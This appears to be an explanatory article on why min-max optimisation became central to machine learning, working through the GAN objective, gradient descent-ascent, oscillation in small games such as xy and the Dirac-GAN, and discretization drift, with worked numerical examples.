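# Why nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems became central in machine learning after GANs and adversarial training

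## Min-max problems and how GANs made them nonconvex and nonconcave

A min-max problem has one function and two sets of variables that pull it in opposite directions. One set, written x, makes the function f(x, y) small, and the other, written y, makes it large:

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{y \in Y}\ f(x, y).$$

For each x, the formula takes the largest value f can reach over y, then selects the x that makes this worst-case value smallest. Game theorists have studied such problems since the 1920s as a model of two players with opposed interests, and engineers use them to design controllers that still work under the worst disturbance in some range.

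Min-max problems became widely used in machine learning after *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples such as images, and the discriminator estimates whether a given sample came from the training data or from the generator. The pair is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Adversarial training became a second large use from 2017 on. It trains a classifier on inputs that have been perturbed, within a fixed limit, to raise its loss as much as possible.

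The classical results on min-max problems require f to be convex in x and concave in y. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint of two points is never above the average of its values at those points, which makes its graph bowl-shaped, and concave if the midpoint value is never below that average. With neural networks, f is generally neither convex in x nor concave in y. In practice, GAN training often fails to settle. The two networks can keep undoing each other's progress, or the generator can end up producing only a few of the kinds of data in the training set. Princeton University's *GAN lecture* contrasts this instability with the training of diffusion models and language models, which lowers a single fixed objective. Much of the research on min-max problems since 2014 comes from trying to work out what, if anything, GAN-style training converges to.

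### Saddle points, stationary points and gradient descent-ascent

The classical notion of a solution is the saddle point, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. It is a pair (x\*, y\*) at which neither side can gain by changing its own variable alone:

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x \in X,\ y \in Y.$$

By the left inequality no other y gives a larger value, and by the right one no other x gives a smaller one.

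If the minimizing player chooses x first and the maximizing player then chooses y, the outcome is the min-max value. If they choose in the reverse order, it is the max-min value. Moving second never hurts a player, so max-min is at most min-max for any function. If a saddle point exists, the two values are equal, so the order of play does not affect the outcome.

A continuous function on a closed and bounded set always has a minimum, even if it is nonconvex, but a min-max problem on such a set may have no saddle point. For example, let x minimise and y maximise f(x, y) = (x − y)², with both variables in [−1, 1]. If x is chosen first, the best y is the end of the interval farther from x, which gives f = (1 + |x|)². This is smallest at x = 0, so the min-max value is 1. If y is chosen first, x can match it, so the max-min value is 0. Because the two values differ, no saddle point exists. *The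 Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses the same function on [0, 1], where the gap runs from 0 to 1/4, to draw this contrast with ordinary minimisation.

This function is convex in x, so the difficulty comes entirely from y. For fixed x, the function is convex in y, where the theory requires concavity, so the best reply jumps from one end of the interval to the other as x crosses zero. Losing concavity in y is in one respect worse than losing convexity in x. Let φ(x) be the largest value of f(x, y) over y. Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, point out that if f is nonconvex in x but still concave in y, the only difficulty is minimising φ. Without concavity in y, one typically cannot even evaluate φ at a single point.

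A stationary point is a weaker notion than a saddle point, requiring only that both gradients be zero, ∇x f = 0 and ∇y f = 0. For f(x, y) = (x − y)², the gradients are 2(x − y) and −2(x − y), so every point on the line x = y is stationary. None of these is a saddle point, because y is meant to maximize f but minimizes it there. In an unconstrained convex-concave problem, every stationary point is a saddle point. The difference matters because the algorithms that scale to neural networks rely on gradients, and a zero gradient does not distinguish a maximum from a minimum.

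The most natural of these algorithms is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, write it as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \beta_t \nabla_y f(x_t, y_t),$$

where α and β are step sizes. In this simultaneous form both players move from the same point. In the alternating form x moves first and y computes its step from the new x, or the other way round. Either way the updates follow the game vector field v = (−∇x f, ∇y f), the direction in which the two gradients jointly move the pair, and the stationary points are the places where v is zero.

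### What mathematicians could prove before 2014

Von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928, for finite games in which each player may randomise. Let A be the table of payoffs, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose its rows and columns. The expected payoff is f(x, y) = xᵀAy. In matching pennies, for example, each player lays down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would have won by turning their coin over. If both players may randomise, playing heads half the time on each side is a saddle point with value zero. Randomising makes a saddle point possible because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, and a linear function is both convex and concave.

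The minimax theorem also holds without linearity. If X and Y are convex and compact (closed and bounded), and f is continuous, convex in x for every y and concave in y for every x, then a saddle point exists. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) credits this extension to Sion's 1958 paper. In most later work, "the" minimax theorem refers to this result.

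Gradient methods for finding the saddle point date from the 1950s. *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation* (2019) cites a 1956 paper by Kose in *Econometrica* and chapters by Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa in a Stanford volume. In 1976 Korpelevich introduced the extragradient method, which takes a trial step before the real one. Nemirovski generalised it in 2004 and, as Ostrovskii and colleagues recount, guaranteed that the error shrinks like 1/T after T iterations, whatever the dimension. If f is also strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, meaning that it curves at least as much as some fixed parabola, the error falls by a constant factor per step. So by 2014 the convex-concave problem had an existence theorem and algorithms with known convergence rates.

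Even in the convex-concave setting, plain GDA had weaker guarantees. With ordinary positive step sizes, it fails on f = xy because the pair (x, y) circles the saddle point or spirals away from it. Shugart and Altschuler find only a few restricted settings in which GDA converges with these step sizes. One is strong curvature on both sides. Another is a convex-concave function with bounded gradients, where the guarantee covers only the average of all the points visited, not the last one. Having to take an average is a small inconvenience for a problem in two real numbers but a much larger one for a neural network.

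### The GAN objective

In a GAN the generator's weights θ take the role of x and the discriminator's weights w take the role of y. Write u for a data point, such as an image. The generator maps a random noise vector z to a sample G(z), and the discriminator maps u to a number D(u) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that u is real. The objective is

$$V(\theta, w) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(u)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

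Both terms of V are negative. A discriminator that is confident and correct brings them close to zero, while one that always outputs 1/2 gives V = 2 log ½ = −log 4 ≈ −1.386. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters w to raise V and the generator's parameters θ to lower it. Only the second term depends on θ, so the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator.

Goodfellow and colleagues train the two networks in turn. Each round begins with k updates of the discriminator. Each update draws a small batch of noise vectors and a small batch of real examples, then moves w one step up the gradient of V averaged over the batches. The generator then gets one update, which draws fresh noise and moves θ one step down the gradient of V with respect to θ. Optimising the discriminator fully before every generator step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead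 to overfitting. In their experiments they set k = 1, which requires the least computation. The procedure is then alternating GDA with noisy gradients, to which they add momentum.

To see what the generator minimises, suppose that the discriminator could be any function at all and always responded perfectly. Let p_g be the distribution of the generator's samples. Then

$$V = \sum_u \Big[\, p_{\text{data}}(u) \log D(u) + p_g(u) \log\big(1 - D(u)\big) \Big],$$

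with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. Because D can take any value at each u independently, one can maximise term by term. The derivative with respect to D(u) is p_data(u)/D(u) − p_g(u)/(1 − D(u)), and setting it to zero gives

$$D^*(u) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(u)}{p_{\text{data}}(u) + p_g(u)}.$$

The logarithm is concave, so this is a maximum. The best discriminator outputs the fraction of samples at u that are real.

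Substituting D\* back into V leaves a cost C that depends on the generator alone. With m = ½(p_data + p_g) for the even mixture of the two distributions, it becomes

$$C(p_g) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average of the two KL terms. The cost therefore reaches its minimum of −log 4 exactly when the generator reproduces the data distribution, and D\* is then 1/2 everywhere.

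A case with two outcomes makes this concrete. Let the data be the tosses of a fair coin, and let the generator produce heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1. The best discriminator assigns heads 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.357 and tails 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833. The cost is

$$0.5 \log 0.357 + 0.5 \log 0.833 + 0.9 \log 0.643 + 0.1 \log 0.167 \approx -1.183,$$

against a minimum of −1.386. The gap of about 0.203 is what the discriminator gains over guessing, and half of it, 0.102, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

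### From distributions to weights

The GAN game is convex-concave if the players choose the distribution p_g and the function D directly, rather than network weights. V is linear in p_g because the probabilities enter only as coefficients in a sum. It is concave in D because D enters through log D and log(1 − D), which are both concave. The linearity in p_g is the same as von Neumann's, since a generator that samples at random amounts to a mixed strategy over outputs.

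Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof relies on the convexity of C(p_g). For each fixed D, the objective is linear in p_g, and C(p_g) is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. The gradient of V at the current best discriminator is a subgradient (a valid slope) of C. So if the discriminator returns to its optimum after every step, and p_g moves in sufficiently small steps, p_g converges to the data distribution, the unique minimum of C. The coin example illustrates the convexity, since generators with heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both give C = −1.183, while an even mixture of the two is the fair coin, which gives C = −1.386.

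Both provisos matter. If the discriminator stays fixed at 0.357 for heads and 0.833 for tails, V is linear in the generator's distribution, and the generator minimizes it by always producing tails, which gives V ≈ −2.398. When the discriminator responds to the new generator, V rises to −0.955, which is worse for the generator than its starting value of −1.183.

The larger difficulty is that training updates the generator's weights θ, and p_g changes only as a result. Averaging two settings of θ does not generally produce the average of their two distributions, so an objective that is convex in p_g need not be convex in θ.

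The GAN objective is linear in the generator's distribution but can be nonconvex in its weights, as a generator with a single weight θ that always outputs the number θ shows. Averaging the distributions for θ = −1 and θ = 1 gives a generator that outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability, while averaging the weights gives θ = 0, a generator that always outputs 0. If the discriminator is fixed at D(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the generator's part of the objective is −log(1 + e^θ), which is −0.313 at θ = −1 and −1.313 at θ = 1. The averaged distribution has the average of these values, −0.813, because the objective is linear in the distribution. At θ = 0 the value is −0.693, which is above the average, so the objective is not convex in θ. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses this kind of one-point generator, with a linear discriminator, as a test problem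 for training algorithms. The objective there is concave in both players' parameters, including those of the generator, which is trying to minimise it.

The same problem arises when the generator uses its noise. In *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) consider one-dimensional data with a generator θ₁z + θ₂ and a linear discriminator. The objective is again concave in the weights of both, for the same reason. A concave function of a linear expression is concave, and for a fixed discriminator the generator's weights enter linearly. They show that such concave-concave regions can extend arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, and they expect convex-concavity to fail for virtually any real parameterisation. *Convergence of GANs Training* (2021) reports a similar result for a problem where the generator can match the data exactly. The data are Gaussian,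 the generator is one linear layer, and the discriminator applies a sigmoid to a linear function of u and u². This discriminator has the right form for the task because the logarithm of the ratio of two Gaussian densities is quadratic. The objective is concave in the discriminator's weights but not necessarily convex in the generator's.

In all three examples, V is still concave in the discriminator's weights, because the discriminator is linear in them before the final sigmoid. Adding one hidden unit is enough to destroy this concavity. Let D(u) be the sigmoid of b·tanh(a·u). Flipping the signs of a and b together leaves the function unchanged, so (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the same V. Their midpoint is (0, 0), where D is 1/2 everywhere and V is −log 4. If the original discriminator did any better than guessing, V is lower at the midpoint than at both endpoints, which is impossible for a concave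 function. Large networks have a great many such symmetries. They are one reason Meitz (2021), in *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks*, regards an extremely large number of solutions as essentially guaranteed for a GAN, and builds his statistical theory around sets of solutions instead of a single one.

Without convexity and concavity, Sion's theorem no longer applies. Gidel and colleagues note that the theorem also requires bounded sets, which network weights do not form, but that limiting the size of the weights easily fixes this. The nonconvexity, however, is intrinsic to learning with neural networks. The old guarantee for averaged GDA does not help either, because it concerns the average of the weights visited during training. That average need not resemble any of the networks along the way, and Shugart and Altschuler call averaged iterates "nonsensical models"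 in the GAN setting.

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this in 2014. Directly after their convergence proof, they noted that in practice they optimised the generator's parameters θ rather than its distribution p_g, that the generator could represent only a limited family of distributions, and that a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) introduced multiple critical points in parameter space. They relied on practical experience with such networks, which they called "a reasonable model to use despite their lack of theoretical guarantees". Nagarajan and Kolter later listed three assumptions of the proof that ordinary GAN training does not meet: updates in function space, networks of unlimited power, and a discriminator fully optimised between generator steps.

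The practical evidence in the original paper was encouraging but fairly thin. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the adversarial nets reached an estimated log-likelihood of 225 on test images, against 214 for the best earlier model in the comparison. On a dataset of faces they reached 2057, with a standard error of 26, against 2110 with a standard error of 50 for a stacked autoencoder. Goodfellow and colleagues computed these estimates by placing a smooth bump around each generated sample and measuring how well the resulting density covered the test set, a method they described as high in variance and poor in high dimensions. They also warned that a generator trained too long against a discriminator that lags behind can map many noise vectors to the same output. The case for the method in 2014 therefore rested on samples that looked good and a sound proof about a version of the game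 that could not be played in practice.

Some convex-concave structure remains in the functions that the networks represent, and Gidel and colleagues make use of it. The functions that a given network can represent do not form a convex set, since the average of two discriminators may be a function that no setting of the same weights reproduces. A larger network, however, can contain several smaller ones and output their average, which makes the set "almost convex". From this they prove that a single pair of sufficiently large networks can form an approximate equilibrium, relative to players of limited capacity, when the payoff is linear in both models. This condition holds for the Wasserstein GAN, a variant that replaces the logarithms with a difference of average discriminator outputs. The result supports training one pair of networks instead of a whole population, but it does not establish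 whether gradient steps on the weights reach the equilibrium. The standard view of that question has changed little. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes the GAN game as nonconvex in one player's parameters and nonconcave in the other's, outside the classical conditions for swapping min and max and for global convergence.

### The non-saturating loss

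Most people who train GANs do not minimise V. Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and the discriminator easily classifies them as fake, so D(G(z)) is close to 0. There, log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and the generator receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in the same paper that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

A discriminator normally computes a real number a, the logit, and passes it through a sigmoid to get D. The derivative with respect to a is −D for the original loss, log(1 − D), and −(1 − D) for the replacement, −log D. Minimizing either loss pushes the generator towards samples with a higher a. For a sample that the discriminator rates at D = 0.01, the original gradient has size 0.01 and the replacement has size 0.99. The two are equal at D = 1/2. The original loss saturates when the discriminator confidently rejects the generator's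 samples, which is when the generator has the most to improve. The replacement is called non-saturating because it avoids this.

With the replacement loss, the game is no longer zero-sum. A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' losses always add up to zero, so a single function f can describe both. Originally, the discriminator's loss is −V and the generator's is V. The replacement changes the generator's loss to the average of −log D(G(z)), and the sum of the two losses then varies. In the coin example, when a fair generator faces a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, the discriminator's loss is 1.386 and the generator's is 0.693, for a total of 2.079. When the generator with heads at 0.9 faces its best discriminator, the losses are 1.183 and 0.945, for a total of 2.128. Because the totals differ, adding a constant to either loss cannot make the game zero-sum. A GAN trained this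 way is therefore not strictly a min-max problem, though it is closely related to one.

In practice, GANs are usually trained with the non-saturating cost rather than the min-max one. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) examined the code and found that the published experiments of the original GAN paper used the non-saturating cost, and that two influential later codebases, those for DCGAN and the "improved GAN", implemented only that cost. It concludes that if either version should be called "standard", it is the non-saturating one.

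For several years the replacement was considered a heuristic, with no theory of its own. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that it also approximately minimises a divergence between the data and the generator's samples, called the softened reverse KL. At the optimal discriminator, −log D\* equals log((p_data + p_g)/p_data). This is the derivative of KL(m‖p_data) with respect to p_g, up to a constant and a factor of two, where m is again the even mixture of data and samples.

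This divergence penalizes a generator much less for missing part of the data than for producing something that never occurs in the data. If the data are a fair coin and the generator produces only heads, KL(m‖p_data) is about 0.131. If the data are all heads and the generator is a fair coin, the divergence is infinite because the generator produces tails, which the data never contain. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.216 in both cases. Shannon and colleagues think this asymmetry partly explains why GANs trained with the non-saturating loss often produce samples of high quality but little variety.

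The change of loss matters much less near a solution. Nagarajan and Kolter study equilibria where the discriminator cannot tell samples from data, and observe that the game's vector field has the same Jacobian (matrix of derivatives) there under both losses. Their results on whether training returns to such an equilibrium after a small disturbance therefore hold for both. Far from equilibrium, where the non-saturating loss was meant to help, the two vector fields differ, so a proof about one may not apply to the other.

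## Oscillation in games small enough to solve by hand

Gradient descent-ascent can fail even in a game where each player controls a single number. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, set an exercise in which one player chooses x to minimise f(x, y) = xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The only saddle point is (0, 0). If either variable is 0, f is 0 whatever the other is, so neither player gains or loses by moving away from the saddle point alone. Goodfellow calls the equilibrium somewhat pathological for this reason.

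The gradient of f with respect to x is y, and the gradient with respect to y is x. If both players take infinitesimally small steps, the pair moves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x.$$

The solution is x(t) = x₀ cos t − y₀ sin t and y(t) = x₀ sin t + y₀ cos t, a circle around the saddle point at the starting radius. The constant radius also follows without solving the equations, because the rate of change of x² + y² is 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. While y is positive, x falls. Once x is negative, y starts to fall too, and when y becomes negative, x starts to rise. Although each player always moves in its own best direction, the pair never gets closer to the saddle point.

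With finite steps of size h, simultaneous GDA does worse than circle. The updates are x − hy and y + hx, and when one squares and adds them the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Each step follows the tangent to the circle, so it ends outside the circle. With h = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01 ≈ 1.005 per step. A full turn takes about 63 steps, and after 100 steps the pair is about 1.64 times as far away as at the start. A smaller step slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. With h = 0.01, the same stretch of time takes 1,000 steps, and the distance still grows by 5%.

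In the alternating form, y moves from the new x, and its update becomes y + h(x − hy). This small change removes the growth. Substituting the two updates shows that

$$x^2 + y^2 - hxy$$

has the same value after every round. For h = 0.1 this is x² + y² − 0.1xy, and the curves on which it is constant are ellipses that are almost circles, so the distance from the solution varies by about 5% and the pair goes round for ever. (Above h = 2 the curves are hyperbolas and the pair escapes.) Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove that two players who alternate in an adversarial game stay bounded and cycle, whereas simultaneous players diverge.

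The average of the alternating points does converge. Every round adds h times the new x to y, so the average of x over T rounds is (y_T − y₀)/(hT), and y_T stays bounded. Starting from (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the average of x is within about 0.01 of zero after 1,000 rounds. Researchers still study alternating GDA on games like this one. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) adds a rule that halves the step size when a running error total grows too large, and its algorithm also returns the average of the points visited.

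### Reading the game Jacobian

For most games there is no neat conserved quantity to find, and the usual tool is the game Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the game vector field v = (−∇x f, ∇y f):

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -f_{xx} & -f_{xy} \\ f_{yx} & f_{yy} \end{pmatrix},$$

where subscripts denote second derivatives. Close to a stationary point, v is approximately J times the displacement from that point. An eigenvalue −a + ib then describes a component of the displacement that changes in size like e^(−at) and rotates at speed b. The real part gives attraction or repulsion and the imaginary part gives rotation. Four small games, each with its stationary point at (0, 0), show the cases.

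| f(x, y) | Eigenvalues of J | Infinitesimal steps | Simultaneous GDA with step h |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 − y²/2 | −1 and −1 | straight in | converges if h < 2 |
| −x²/2 − y²/2 | 1 and −1 | x runs away | diverges for every h |
| xy | i and −i | circle | spirals out for every h |
| 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y² | −0.1 ± i | spiral in | converges if h < 0.198 |

The last column follows from the fact that one simultaneous step multiplies each component by 1 + h(−a + ib). This factor has size below 1 exactly when

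$$h < \frac{2a}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

Rotation can therefore make convergence impractically slow even where it is guaranteed in theory. If the eigenvalues have real part a = 0.01 and there is no rotation, any step size below 200 works. If the imaginary part is b = 10 instead, the step size must be below 0.0002. If the real part is exactly zero, the eigenvalues alone do not determine how a nonlinear game behaves, because the higher-order terms also matter.

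When both variables minimise the same function, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps cannot cycle, because the function falls all along the path and the path therefore cannot return to a point it has left. J is then minus the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter, so its eigenvalues are all real. Gradient descent can still zigzag across a narrow valley if the step is too large, and momentum can make it oscillate.

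In a min-max problem one player's gradient has its sign reversed, so the mixed derivative appears in J with a minus sign in one row and a plus sign in the other. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) and *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) build a theory on this observation. Any Jacobian splits uniquely into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. A game with only the symmetric part is a "potential game" and behaves like the minimisation of a single function. A game with only the antisymmetric part, such as xy, is a "Hamiltonian game", named after the energy-conserving systems of mechanics. In a zero-sum game, the symmetric part contains each player's curvature in its own variable, and the antisymmetric part contains the coupling between the players. For a fixed eigenvector, the real part of the eigenvalue depends only on the symmetric part, so any attraction has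 to come from the players' own curvature.

Since xy is convex-concave, rotation is a separate problem from nonconvexity.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to one parameter per player. All the data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs its single weight θ. The discriminator's logit at a point u is wu, so its single weight w is a slope: if w is positive, it rates points further to the right as more likely to be real. A distribution concentrated at one point is called a Dirac distribution, hence the name Dirac-GAN. With the original GAN loss the objective is

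$$V(\theta, w) = -\log 2 - \log\big(1 + e^{w\theta}\big).$$

(Mescheder and colleagues give the logit the opposite sign, which changes only the direction of rotation.)

Restricting the discriminator to linear functions loses nothing here. If θ is not 0, a steep enough slope separates the generator's output from the data as well as desired, and the supremum of V over w matches the Jensen-Shannon divergence up to constants. No finite slope attains that supremum unless θ is 0, so a best discriminator exists only in that case.

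As with the one-weight generator in the previous section, the generator's loss is nonconvex: for any nonzero w it is concave in θ. The gradients give

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = w\,\sigma(w\theta), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -\theta\,\sigma(w\theta),$$

where σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The only stationary point is θ = w = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The concavity vanishes there, since the second derivative in θ is proportional to w². What remains is

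$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues ±i/2. More generally, if the objective is ℓ(wθ) plus a constant for some smooth function ℓ, the eigenvalues are ±ℓ′(0)i. In the Wasserstein GAN, without its limit on the discriminator's slope, ℓ is linear and the game is xy with a change of sign.

Multiplying the first equation by θ and the second by w and adding the results gives zero, so θ² + w² stays constant, just as in xy. This rules out the slow convergence that imaginary eigenvalues would still allow. Simultaneous steps increase θ² + w² at every learning rate and from every starting point except the equilibrium. With alternating steps, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles and no sign of convergence. Neither extra discriminator updates per generator update nor different learning rates for the two players helped.

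One lap of the circle shows what goes wrong. The generator starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator, w = 0. The real data lie to the left, so the discriminator's slope w becomes negative and the generator moves left. The slope keeps steepening until the generator reaches the target at θ = 0. There the slope is at its steepest, w = −1, and it pushes the generator past the target. The fake samples now lie to the left of the data, so the slope starts to flatten. It reaches zero when the generator is at θ = −1, as far from the target as at the start, and the second half of the lap repeats the first in the other direction.

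At the target, real and generated samples coincide, so V equals −log 4 for every slope and the gradient with respect to w is zero. Since nothing in the objective flattens the discriminator there, a generator that starts exactly on the data will leave it if the discriminator has a nonzero slope.

The non-saturating loss changes the dynamics only slightly. It leaves the Jacobian at the equilibrium unchanged, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that with infinitesimal steps the pair now spirals inwards, at a distance that shrinks like 1/√t. Near the equilibrium, shrinking the distance from 1 to 0.1 takes roughly 800 units of time, or about 60 laps, and shrinking it further to 0.01 takes about 80,000 units. Finite simultaneous steps also push the pair outwards. For h = 0.1, the two effects balance at a distance of about 0.45, where the pair keeps circling.

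### Data with and without a density

A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter had proved that GAN training with small simultaneous steps converges exponentially fast near a suitable equilibrium, which seems to be the opposite result. The theorem holds despite the concave-concave regions near the equilibrium.

The proof turns on the Jacobian at a point where the generator matches the data and the discriminator's logit is zero on them. With one weight per player it has the form

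$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & p \\ -p & -q \end{pmatrix}.$$

The generator's own curvature is zero because a discriminator that cannot tell samples apart gives every nearby generator the same value. This removes the nonconvexity where it could have prevented stability. The discriminator's own curvature is q, which for the original loss is half the average, over the data, of the squared rate at which the logit changes with w. The two eigenvalues add to −q and multiply to p², so if q is positive and p is not zero, both have negative real parts. Damping in the discriminator alone is enough, because the coupling passes it on to the generator. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the matrix version of this result for networks with many weights.

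In the Dirac-GAN the logit is wu, its rate of change with w is u, and all the data are at u = 0. So q = 0 and the damping is gone. Spreading the data out restores it. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the generator produces the same distribution shifted by θ. Then q = s²/2, and the eigenvalues are

$$-\frac{s^2}{4} \pm \sqrt{\frac{s^4}{16} - \frac14}.$$

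Mescheder and colleagues derive this formula while studying added noise as a remedy, but it also applies to data that are already spread out. For s below √2, simultaneous GDA converges near the equilibrium if the step size h is less than 2s². With s = 1, almost any reasonable step size works, but the limit falls to 0.02 with s = 0.1 and to 0.0002 with s = 0.01. The theorem and the counterexample therefore differ in degree, and data with a very small spread behave for practical purposes like the Dirac-GAN.

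Nagarajan and Kolter's condition is that every generator close to the equilibrium has the same support as the data, where the support of a distribution is roughly the set of points it can produce. This holds, for instance, if both distributions have densities that are positive everywhere. If all the data are at 0, a generator that produces only the point θ = 0.01 violates the condition, and so does one with any other nonzero θ, however small.

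Whether image GANs violate this assumption depends on the geometry of images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, but most settings of those values look like static, and many researchers expect natural images to lie on or near a surface of far lower dimension. The generator's images often must lie on such a surface, because a smooth network that turns 100 noise values into an image can reach a surface of at most 100 dimensions. A small change in the network's weights can lift that surface off the data, just as changing θ moves the generator's point off 0. The data then constrain the discriminator along the data surface but do not constrain its slope at right angles to it, and that slope can drive the generator off the data surface again. Nagarajan and Kolter also prove a version of their result for mismatched supports, which requires the equilibrium discriminator to be zero on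 the supports of nearby generators as well. Mescheder and colleagues object that this is hard to arrange without knowing in advance where the data lie.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge further limits to the theorem. It describes only behavior close to an equilibrium, and it does not show that a suitable equilibrium exists. It also requires a loss with curvature, which the Wasserstein GAN lacks. Their example of this last limit uses data spread evenly over [−1, 1], a generator that multiplies its noise by one weight, and a discriminator with logit wu². With the original loss, the eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.33i and the plotted paths spiral in to the equilibrium. With the Wasserstein loss, they are about ±0.67i and the paths orbit it.

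In 2016 Goodfellow wrote that there was no theoretical argument for or against convergence when the players update the weights of deep networks. The Dirac-GAN is a GAN that does not converge, so any general proof of convergence needs an assumption that excludes it. Its discriminator keeps a nonzero slope after the generator has reached the data, and researchers can look for the same mechanism in larger models.

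A model with two parameters cannot show how often that mechanism operates in large networks. A large discriminator has curvature in many directions that the Dirac-GAN lacks. Mescheder and colleagues identify two kinds of stable equilibrium that ordinary GANs may have without any remedy, but they leave open when these exist for high-dimensional data. Goodfellow's remark that GANs "often seem to oscillate", moving from one kind of sample to another without settling, fits the toy games, but it is an impression from practice. Direct measurements of rotation in trained networks came later.

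### The error from finite steps

In the game xy, infinitesimal steps circle, simultaneous finite steps spiral out, and alternating finite steps trace an ellipse. An analysis of the continuous motion can therefore give the wrong answer about the algorithm people run. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls the gap between the continuous motion and the finite steps "discretization drift" and derives a formula for it using backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics. The method finds a slightly altered continuous motion that matches the finite steps more closely, which reduces the error per step from order h² to order h³, where h is the step size.

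For simultaneous GDA in a zero-sum game with equal step sizes, x behaves as if it were descending

$$f + \frac{h}{4}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 - \frac{h}{4}\|\nabla_y f\|^2,$$

and y behaves as if it were descending the negative of this function. The first added term makes x seek places where its own gradient is small. Ordinary gradient descent has the same term, and Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, describes its effect there as beneficial. The second term exists only in games, and it makes each player increase the size of the other's gradient.

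For the game xy, simultaneous gradient steps of size h approximately follow dx/dt = −y + (h/2)x and dy/dt = x + (h/2)y, so the distance from the origin grows like e^(ht/2). After 100 steps of size 0.1, this predicts growth by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.649, close to the exact 1.645. If x moves first and y second, the added term for y changes sign, and the decay it causes in y cancels the growth in x.

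Drift can also decide whether a game converges. Rosca and colleagues give an example equivalent to f = 0.045x² − xy + 0.045y² with a step of 0.2. Its Jacobian has eigenvalues of about ±0.996i, so infinitesimal steps circle (0, 0). Simultaneous steps diverge, while alternating steps converge very slowly to (0, 0). Like the stationary points of (x − y)², (0, 0) is not a saddle point.

To test whether drift matters beyond toy games, Rosca and colleagues trained GANs with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They used plain stochastic gradient steps, without momentum that could mask the effect, and searched over learning rates with five random seeds for each setting. They judged the results by the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises confidently and that cover many classes. With the original zero-sum loss, simultaneous updates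 did substantially worse than alternating ones. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which follows the continuous motion much more closely, also improved on plain gradient steps when both players had the same learning rate. Adding terms to the losses that cancel the cross-player part of the drift raised simultaneous training to the level of Runge-Kutta, which is fairly direct evidence that this part of the drift had made simultaneous training worse.

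These comparisons suggest that much of the trouble with simultaneous updates came from step size, since following the continuous motion more closely gave better images. They do not show that the continuous motion converged. The result also depends on the loss. When Rosca and colleagues repeated the comparison with the non-saturating loss, switching between simultaneous and alternating updates made little difference.

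## Experiments on mode collapse

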